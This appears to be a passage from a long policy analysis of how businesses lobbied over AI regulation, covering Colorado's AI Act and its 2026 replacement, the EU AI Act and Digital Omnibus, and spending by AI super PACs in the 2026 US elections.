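Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in May 2024. It covered decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, as the New Mexico Legislature's *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act, SB24-205* explains. Soon after signing the law, Governor Jared Polis promised to revise it because of the technology industry's concerns, as did the attorney general and the law's main sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez.

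Other businesses also campaigned against the law. Richards cited a Common Sense Institute estimate that its effects on deployers would leave Colorado with up to 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less in output. The institute is a think tank that favours free enterprise, and nobody could test its estimate because the law never took effect.

An attempt to amend the law failed in the spring of 2025. In August, during a special session that Polis had called mainly to fix the state budget, Rodriguez announced a deal that included joint and several liability. The deal collapsed within a day. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer, labour and education groups had agreed but "big tech" had refused to accept the liability, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

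If Rodriguez was right, some deployers had sided with consumer groups against developers. But the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also opposed the provision. Its president, Loren Furman, said it would bring "higher legal risks for all businesses", according to *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* in The Sum & Substance, which the Chamber publishes. Organisations of school boards and school executives welcomed a delay because they couldn't afford to comply by February 2026. Legislators moved the start date to 30 June.

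Polis then set up a task force, as the Colorado Chamber had recommended. It included technology companies, other businesses, unions and consumer advocates, and met partly in private. Rodriguez wanted to keep the requirement to assess systems in advance for discrimination, but venture capitalists and start-ups objected to the cost, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). He gave it up to preserve the agreement.

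In April 2026 xAI also sued to overturn the old law, the US Justice Department joined the case, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for now. The legislature passed the replacement in less than two weeks, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; disclose risks | Give deployers documents on intended uses, types of training data and known limits; tell them about important updates |
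| Deployers | Take reasonable care; assess risks regularly; publish detailed disclosures | Tell people that AI is involved; explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days; offer correction of errors and, where commercially reasonable, human review |
| Liability | No division of fault in discrimination cases | Courts divide fault between developer and deployer |
| Start date | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

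In the hiring example, the replacement law would probably divide the payment by fault, with the developer paying $2.8 million and the retailer $1.2 million. The developer pays only if the retailer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also cancels contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately.

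Rodriguez blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). Money is probably not the whole explanation, because schools and small companies had their own objections, and Rodriguez himself said the bill reflected the Trump administration's different approach to AI. A spokesperson for a coalition of unions and consumer groups called the result a good first step, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

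The lobbying then moved to the attorney general's rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber asked for at least 12 more months to comply (Crenshaw, 2026). The October draft would require a deployer to name each source of the personal data behind a decision, and would presume that the deployer knows where its suppliers got their data. The Chamber wanted deployers to disclose only categories of sources.

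He had a good argument against the presumption, because the law requires a deployer to disclose data sources only to the extent that the developer has told it about them. But the Chamber could have asked Colorado to make developers give deployers more information. Instead, it asked for deployers to be allowed to disclose less to consumers, which solves the deployers' problem without burdening developers.

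Technology companies, banks and other businesses pressed for changes to the draft, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Developers and deployers may argue over who should pay, but they share an interest in weakening rules on the use of AI. As of 20 November, the law was still due to take effect on 1 January, the same day as similar rules in California, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

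### The creative industries as suppliers

Authors, musicians, news publishers and film studios produce much of the material that developers use to train AI, and often have not agreed to this use. They generally want developers to ask permission, pay for a licence and disclose which works they used. Developers argue that American copyright law already allows much of this training as fair use. In 2025 Google asked the White House to keep data accessible for AI learning, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). The White House's 2026 framework favoured developers by avoiding compulsory licences.

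Disclosure matters to copyright owners because they can't easily charge for a use they can't prove. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over about 500,000 books, or roughly $3,000 a book. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The authors could identify the books because the lawsuit had revealed which pirate collections Anthropic had downloaded. At $3,000 a book, disclosing another 100,000 pirated books could cost a developer $300 million.

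A detailed list of training data could also help competitors copy a model, which gives developers a reason to resist disclosure even if they pirated nothing. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data that states whether it includes copyrighted material. xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

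In 2024 Adam Schiff, then a House member from Los Angeles, proposed a stricter bill. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to send the US Copyright Office a summary of the copyrighted works they had used. Actors' and writers' unions and the main trade association for record companies supported the bill.

The creative industries are useful but unreliable allies for people who want transparency about safety. A list of the novels a model was trained on is almost useless for judging whether it can help someone attack a power grid. A publisher may also lose interest in a disclosure law once it has a licensing deal. News Corp signed one with OpenAI in 2024, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, while the *New York Times* was suing OpenAI. Many media companies also use AI themselves, so they share some of manufacturers' reasons for opposing strict rules on its use.

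### Why deployers rarely campaign for frontier safety law

Firms that use AI would benefit from tested and documented models, but advocacy groups, auditors and some developers have been much more prominent supporters of frontier safety bills. One explanation is that the benefits are spread across many firms. Suppose independent testing saved each of 10,000 manufacturers $20,000 a year, or $200 million in total. A $5 million campaign for a testing law would be well worth it for the group, but no single manufacturer would pay for it. A trade association could split the cost among its members, but the US Chamber of Commerce also has Microsoft and Google as members.

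The benefit to each deployer may also be small because frontier laws such as SB 53 address catastrophic risks, while a manufacturer wants to know how often a model misses a cracked part. As with banks, small companies need a law on this more than large ones do but are less able to afford lobbying for it.

Deployers could also keep quiet because they depend on their suppliers. A company that has built its operations around one developer's model may worry that criticising the developer would affect the prices it pays or its access to new versions. There is little direct evidence for this, and some large customers do criticise their suppliers in public, as JPMorgan Chase did over software security. Manufacturers have also fought hyperscalers over electricity costs.

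The associations' own letters offer better evidence that they fear wider regulation. NAM opposed routine outside audits for companies in general, and that position is easier to defend if NAM doesn't demand audits for AI developers. The boundary between developers and firms that use AI is also uncertain. Under Colorado's new law, a company can become a developer if it substantially modifies a general AI system to make hiring decisions, unless it uses the system only internally. A manufacturer that sells AI-enabled products has even more reason to worry about duties on developers.

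Colorado's replacement law is the closest thing to a counterexample from 2026. Hospitals and other deployers helped negotiate it, and it gives them much of the information that Crain had wanted shared voluntarily. But the law does not regulate frontier models as such, and it generally excludes chatbots whose suppliers don't offer them for consequential decisions and forbid that use in their terms. If the retailer had ranked its applicants with such a chatbot anyway, it would probably have to pay the whole $4 million itself.

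## Why did European industry divide over the AI Act?

European companies mostly accepted that the EU would regulate AI, but they disagreed about who should bear the duties. In 2023 Europe's leading model developers wanted light rules for models, while small technology companies wanted those developers to take on some of the duties. In 2025 developers and large users of AI together asked for a delay. Machinery makers wanted to be regulated only under their own product-safety law, and in 2026 they got most of what they wanted.

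### How the act divides the duties

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties by level of risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that their systems are accurate. Chatbot makers must ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. Makers of most other systems have almost no duties.

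An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use, for example in hiring or border control. It can also be high-risk because it keeps a product safe and that product already needs an independent safety assessment, as many medical devices do. The act sorts the relevant product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. Makers of products in Section A, which originally included machinery, must comply with both their product law and the AI Act. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the EU instead writes similar AI requirements into the product law.

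The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers must summarise their training data, adopt a copyright policy and give documentation to companies that build on the model, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of the largest models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

### What businesses said in 2020

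The best systematic evidence on what European businesses wanted predates the act. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) uses the 1,216 responses to a public consultation that the European Commission held from February to June 2020. The paper excludes private citizens, unidentified respondents and organisations outside the EU, leaving 505 responses, of which 201 came from companies and business associations.

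Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as safety risks and discrimination, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). They also rated six possible legal requirements, on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six ratings. The table shows the averages their statistical model predicts for each group.

| | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
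|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

All the groups were worried and wanted binding rules, but businesses were less worried and wanted looser ones. The gap between businesses and the other groups was also wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. On a five-point scale, businesses' predicted support for requirements fell from about 4.4 in countries with the weakest sectors on the study's index to about 4.1 in those with the strongest. That fits the idea that companies with more to gain from AI want more freedom to develop it, though the difference is modest.

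Technology companies supported mandatory requirements about as much as other businesses did, averaging 4.06 against 4.22. But the Commission had not asked who should carry out each requirement. A carmaker and a software company could both rate human oversight as very important while each expected the other to pay for it. The consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it is weak evidence of views on general-purpose models. Respondents chose to take part, and a high rating did not commit them to anything. Their answers show what they were willing to tell the Commission, but not what they would lobby hard for or whether what they said changed the law.

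*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, sorted 326 position papers from the same consultation by theme. Companies appeared in every group, and business organisations wrote about 14.5 per cent of the papers in the group most concerned with rights. A separate group formed around medicine and other fields that already had safety laws. The boundaries between groups are rough because Lake's method classified only about 9 per cent of the sentences, but the medical group foreshadowed a later dispute.

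### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the act, in April 2021, barely dealt with general-purpose models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose obligations on their developers, and about 150 executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules. That November, when negotiations were nearly over, the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for the models. They proposed that developers publish information about their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

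France had Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company, owned shares in it and lobbied for lighter rules. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced about $500 million in funding from investors including SAP and Bosch. Italy had no developer of similar prominence, so national champions explain its position less well.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared models to programming languages and argued that the law should regulate the products people build with them. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted binding duties on the makers of large models. Otherwise, its members would have to prove the safety of products built on models they couldn't inspect.

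Suppose 500 small companies build products on one model, and each spends €50,000 testing it for the same weaknesses, for a total of €25 million. The developer might do those tests once for €2 million, and could find more faults because it knows how it trained the model. Mensch's argument is therefore weak for faults that every product inherits from the model. It is stronger for harms that depend on how the model is used, since the developer can't check how well every customer's hiring software treats older applicants.

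American deployers have rarely campaigned for duties on developers, probably because they faced different laws from European deployers. The AI Act was going to regulate high-risk products in any case, so a small company that built one could expect to bear any duty that the model developer escaped. Most of the United States had no comparable law on the use of AI, so a deployer could hope that neither company would have such duties.

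The three governments represented about 47 per cent of the EU's population, but at least four countries are needed to block a law in the Council, where national governments vote. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with the heaviest for those presumed to pose systemic risk, including any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. None of the models Mistral had released came near that level. All member states endorsed the deal in February 2024.

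Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in it. Members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had asked for lighter rules in the name of European independence. Lighter rules for models would have helped Microsoft and OpenAI too, though the deal didn't make Mistral's earlier argument false. In 2024 Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build the largest models, less than a year after Germany had backed its position.

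### The letter to "stop the clock"

In a July 2025 letter, European executives asked the Commission to pause the act for two years, including the rules for general-purpose models due a few weeks after the letter and the high-risk rules due in August 2026. They argued that the EU had not finished the standards and guidance companies needed to comply. The EU AI Champions Initiative lists 58 signatories.

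The signatories include the model developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, large users of AI such as Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and Lufthansa, and several start-up associations. General Catalyst, an American venture firm that had invested in Mistral, leads the initiative. ASML also signed, and became Mistral's largest shareholder two months later.

Developers and users could agree on a delay more easily than on how to share the duties, because a delay postponed both groups' duties. But the two-year delay that users requested would also postpone the documents that the act would make developers give to companies building on their models. Users either expected to get that information by contract or cared more about postponing their own duties.

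Siemens and SAP are not among the signatories, although Siemens Energy, a separate company, is. Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, refused to sign a letter asking for a delay because he thought it did not go far enough, according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*. Busch and SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, wanted the EU to revise the act, and to reform its rules on data before spending money on data centres. Busch called the EU's Data Act "toxic" for digital businesses, and Klein warned against simply copying the American approach.

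Each company's position suits its business. Siemens sells factory equipment and the software that runs it, so delaying the act would only have postponed its overlap with product law. SAP sells software that companies use to manage staff, and the act treats AI for hiring and promotion as high-risk. SAP therefore had more to gain from changes to the rules on how AI is used than from an exemption for machines.

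Some governments also wanted a delay. Poland had suggested a pause in June, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission had published a voluntary code of practice in July to help developers meet those duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others must show compliance in some other way.

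About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, which the Commission updates, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Mistral and Black Forest Labs had asked for a two-year pause in the rules they then signed up to. These positions were consistent, because once the Commission had refused the pause, signing was probably the cheapest way to comply.

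Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta had a particular reason to object to safety duties, because it released model weights that it could not take back or monitor once other people had copies.

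TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, accusing the rest of "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed. By not signing the chapters on transparency and copyright, xAI avoided commitments about its training data, a subject it later sued California over. Its partial signature shows its view of safety rules separately from its view of disclosure, which a full signature would not have done.

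### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, four months after it refused a pause, the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would start six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were ready. They would start no later than December 2027 for high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products. The July letter may have influenced the Commission, but the late standards also gave it a practical reason to change its mind.

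The Parliament and the national governments dropped the link to standards and adopted fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They chose the latest dates that the Commission's plan had allowed. Companies help to write the standards and could have gained time by finishing them slowly, so fixing the dates removed an incentive to delay. The table shows the dates in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July.

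| Rules | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
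| High-risk AI in Section A products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Similar rules due in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |

Companies got a 16-month delay for high-risk uses and a 12-month delay for products, while developers of general-purpose models got none. The delay could also permanently exempt more high-risk systems from the rules. If a company sells the first unit of a system before the rules start, it can generally keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

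### What the machinery makers obtained

VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, mainly wanted lawmakers to move machinery from Section A to Section B. If they wouldn't, it preferred the original act to a complicated compromise. Its position paper is in the German parliament's lobby register, which, unlike American lobbying reports, shows what an organisation asked for.

The association had political and industry support. In April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz told German chief executives that he would try to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket", according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. More than 50 European and national associations also signed an industry letter that included the demand. Stockopedia reported that negotiators agreed in May to move machinery, after calls from companies such as Siemens and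 ASML.

VDMA did less well on the definition of a "safety component", which determines which AI systems in products count as high-risk. It wanted to exclude components that a product needs to function. Under that wording, AI that controls a vehicle's main brakes might not have counted, because the vehicle can't work without brakes. The final definition has no such exception, and it still covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, even if the maker didn't intend it for safety.

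DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) reported that the machinery change would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The technology industry association took the figure from a report by the German AI Association and General Catalyst's research institute. The German AI Association had signed the "stop the clock" letter and General Catalyst had organised it, so the estimate needs independent checking.

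The saving also depends on how the Commission writes equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, as the regulation requires. Suppose a manufacturer would have spent €300,000 on testing its AI and another €100,000 on paperwork and assessments because two laws applied. If the new requirements match the old ones, it saves the €100,000 but still has to pay for the tests. Even this smaller saving is uncertain, because the original act already let manufacturers combine much of the paperwork.

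Unions fear that workers could lose protection. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (2026), Ståhl and Romani, senior officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, describe a forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. They object that manufacturers can rely on technical standards until the law catches up. They call the period until August 2028 a limbo, but the Omnibus delayed the rules for other products until the same date. Moving machinery to Section B would create an extra gap in protection only if the Commission missed the deadline, if the Parliament or the governments blocked its text, or if the new requirements were weaker. Workers and employers took opposite sides here, unlike in most disputes over chip exports, because a faulty machine could injure workers.

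Makers of medical devices wanted similar relief. In September 2025, *Rückmeldung zu Herausforderungen der MedTech Industrie bzgl. des AI Acts* (Henkel, 2025), an email sent on behalf of a manufacturer, offered the German economics ministry examples of where the act was unworkable. Negotiators considered exempting medical devices and toys but decided against it, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement*. Those industries may still get partial relief, because the Commission must decide by August 2027 where product laws already provide equal protection. In July 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry found the EU's deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

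### Champions and manufacturers

Mistral and the machinery makers won over their governments in different ways. Machinery companies employ about a million people in Germany, so a chancellor has reason to listen to them even before they lobby. Mistral had fewer than 50 employees in late 2023, so it could not threaten to cut many jobs. It offered France the prospect of an AI industry that didn't depend on American companies, and it had a former minister to make the case. Its influence would have been hard to predict from its number of lobbyists or its spending in Brussels.

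To help one or two companies, France and Germany opposed binding rules for any general-purpose models, which would also have exempted much larger American developers. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold protected small European developers while weakening safety oversight much less. Developers lose that protection as they grow, and Mistral has since trained models that probably exceed the threshold.

The machinery makers wanted to deal with one law and one set of inspectors, and they got that without any change to the duties on frontier developers. A manufacturer could consistently want both relief for its own products and strict testing of the models it buys. In its paper, VDMA asks only for the relief. But a government that has exempted one industry will find it harder to refuse the next, and in December 2025 the Commission had already proposed to end the overlap between the AI Act and the rules for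 medical devices.

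## Does business money get the policy it pays for?

Money helps a business get meetings with officials and probably makes the policy it wants slightly more likely, but it often fails to secure that policy. In the 2026 US elections, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for Congress, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. A swing against Republicans explains many of those defeats. Businesses have done better on technical questions that few voters follow.

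### Why influence is hard to measure

A legislator who takes a company's money and votes its way may have planned to vote that way anyway. Companies prefer to give to politicians who agree with them, so donations and votes would match even if the money changed nothing. Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry's spending on President Trump's incoming administration produced clear returns in policy. But Trump had promised in 2023 to cancel President Biden's order on AI safety, so the fact that he cancelled it in 2025 is weak evidence that the money worked.

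The opposite mistake is to miss influence that leaves no record. Suppose ten state legislators each plan an AI safety bill, and six give up after seeing the industry spend millions of dollars on advertisements attacking a colleague. The other four introduce their bills, and the industry defeats one. The public record shows that the industry stopped one bill in four, but it stopped seven of the ten that were planned.

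*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. The researchers randomly chose which offices were told that the members were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their office knew. This is good evidence that donations buy access, but it doesn't show that they change votes.

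### What happens on most issues

The broadest study of American lobbying is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They asked a random sample of lobbyists what they were working on and followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years each. On more than half the issues, policy didn't change. The side with more money won only about half the time.

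One reason is that rich companies often had poor allies and often faced other rich companies. Existing policy also reflected earlier contests, so wealthy groups may already have had much of what they wanted. The sample covered only issues that somebody was paid to work on. If poor people's problems rarely attract lobbyists, money could strongly influence what Congress discusses without the study detecting it.

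These results suggest that AI companies will find it easier to block a federal law than to pass one. For example, the large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but Congress did not pass it.

Lobbying can be a good investment even when it barely changes a policy's chance of passing. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on whether an energy policy passed but earned companies an average return of more than 130 per cent. The tax credit that OpenAI wanted for data centres could have been worth $140 billion to the companies building them. Raising its chance of passing by a hundredth of a percentage point would have been worth $14 million on average, more than ten times what OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

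### Studies of capture in AI policy

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how the industry could capture American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what officials regard as the problem), thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. The counts reflect which methods the experts noticed and don't measure how much any method changed policy. Experts may find it easier to notice lobbying than to notice that a bill was never introduced.

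A newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined what companies tell regulators in writing. It collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, dropped duplicates and very short comments, and used language models to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

The study found less technical evidence in business comments than in other people's, the reverse of what we would expect if companies were flooding regulators with it. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university's cited nearly ten. Advocacy groups cited more than twice as many as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations.

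Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are probably not how companies capture regulators. But citations are an imperfect measure of useful information. A chipmaker that uses its own sales records to tell an agency how many products a rule would cover may cite nothing and still supply the most important fact the agency receives. The study also measures what commenters told agencies, not what agencies changed, and it can't cover rules that had no comment period, such as the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China.

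Studies of other regulations disagree about whether comments have an effect. Early studies, which Tran and colleagues review, found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters, but later studies with more data found that they did. In one analysis of 854 federal rules, agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Agencies may cite a company's comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

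### The super PACs and their model

The AI industry copied its election strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the strategy as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties. In 2024, crypto super PACs spent about $133 million on races for 67 seats in Congress, including $40 million on the Ohio Senate race, where their opponent Sherrod Brown lost. The largest of these PACs, Fairshake, helped elect more than 50 candidates, according to GZERO Media.

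A large super PAC can influence legislators without spending money on their races. One with $100 million can afford only ten $10 million attacks, but every legislator may worry about being a target.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Meta |
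| Aim | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safety rules | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Money | $125 million | $40 million from Anthropic, $1 million from Amodei | Reportedly $65 million |

The first two columns draw mainly on Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Meta's figure comes from a February 2026 *New York Times* report. Meta's committees include the American Technology Excellence Project and another that works only in California. They concentrate on state elections, so federal totals omit most of their money, even though states have passed most of the country's AI laws.

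Anthropic gave its $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Sledge reports that Anthropic ruled out spending the money on elections. But the nonprofit gave more than $24 million to super PACs, and a gift that pays for its other work can free up money for campaigns. Leading the Future's money has also been hard to trace. The group sent more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

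Both networks have an arm for each party, and their advertisements often don't mention AI. Leading the Future's money paid for an advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. A victory for one of these candidates is therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

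### $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district in 2026. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on his candidacy in the Democratic primary, 42 per cent of their total primary spending. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First and its allies spent most of the rest supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

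Leading the Future defeated its target, but the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and has since called for "aggressive federal regulation", according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Public First spent much more than Leading the Future and still lost.

The attack may even have helped Bores by bringing him attention and a wealthy ally. A lawyer at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved. But he might also have risen as voters learned about the candidates. Other legislators could draw different lessons from the race, since writing a safety bill can bring $8 million of hostile advertising but also a larger sum in support.

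Overall, the primary results looked much better for both networks. By the summer, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 preferred candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, according to CNBC. Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. But many of these candidates would have won without the networks' support.

### Safe seats and close races in November

*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that, across the two industries, competitive races made up 26 per cent of the contests but 72 per cent of the spending, while safe bets made up 61 per cent of the contests and 18 per cent of the spending. It counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, rated it a toss-up or leaning to one party.

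This pattern makes it easy to advertise a high success rate. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to losing candidates. Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

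We can learn little about AI from the combined totals for both industries because that one crypto campaign is so large. The table therefore shows only the money from AI-focused groups in competitive races. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for the Republican, linked to Leading the Future | Democrat |
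| Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate | $2.1 million for the Republicans, mainly from the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future | Democrats |
| Alabama's 2nd district | $960,000 for the Republican in the primary, from Public First | Democrat |
| North Carolina's 1st district | $509,000 for the Republican in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from the Guardrails Alliance | Democrat |
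| Colorado's 8th district | $600,000 against the Republican, from Public First | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for the Republican in the primary, from Public First | Republican |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the super PACs' spending on the race at $4.8 million, but the figure is uncertain. AI was an issue in that race at least, since the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

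Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It won clearly in Colorado but had also supported the losing Republican in Alabama. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election and mostly chose safe seats, so its supporters could answer that most of its preferred candidates won. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

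Donations to a candidate in a safe seat don't change who wins, but they may still help the donor, because the member will be in Congress next year and knows who helped. If donors get meetings more easily, as Kalla and Broockman found, a small gift to a certain winner could be worth more than a large one to a candidate who loses. Election wins are therefore a poor measure of what the AI industry gained. A better measure would be whether members who received help changed their positions on AI bills more than similar members who received none.

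### Other causes of the defeats

Republicans lost eight of the nine races in the table, whichever AI network had backed or opposed them, so a candidate's party predicts the result much better than the source of the AI money. Raw Story's *GOP candidates privately point fingers at Trump* (2026) reports that many Republican candidates had privately blamed Trump for their difficulties weeks before the election. Democrats won control of Congress even though Elon Musk spent an estimated $474 million to keep it Republican, according to The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026).

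Suppose Republican candidates lost four out of five close races across the country. A super PAC that backed ten of those candidates at random would expect eight to lose, even if nobody cared about AI. To show that AI money hurt its candidates, a researcher would have to find that they did worse than similar Republicans who hadn't received any.

Primaries and races without a Republican frontrunner avoid some of this problem. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* cites the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a tech-friendly Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, by a progressive challenger. The swing against Republicans can't explain that result, but it is a single race, and the article's two writers lead a group that campaigned against the industry.

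Leading the Future also had trouble with donors. It received no donations between July and September. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested, and the investor Ron Conway regretted donating, according to Hashim and Irwin. They think it alienated donors from one party by helping the other, as Fairshake had done. In October it supported a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act with $200,000, which is hard to reconcile with its original purpose.

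Leading the Future's opponents were also organised. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the Guardrails Alliance super PAC attacked candidates from both parties in competitive districts. More than 50 campaign groups also asked politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, according to QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*. Such pressure might lead a politician to turn down help that would have been welcome a year earlier.

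### Has public attention weakened the industry?

Voters paid more attention to AI in 2026, which by Culpepper's theory should have weakened the industry. A *Wall Street Journal* poll found that 56 per cent of voters considered data centres a key issue in their choice for Congress. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70 per cent opposed building AI data centres in their area.

The clearest evidence comes from votes on data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, Stan reports. Swings between the parties affect these results less than they affect elections, because voters aren't choosing between candidates. But opponents are most likely to force a vote where a project is already unpopular, so voters elsewhere might not reject data centres at the same rate.

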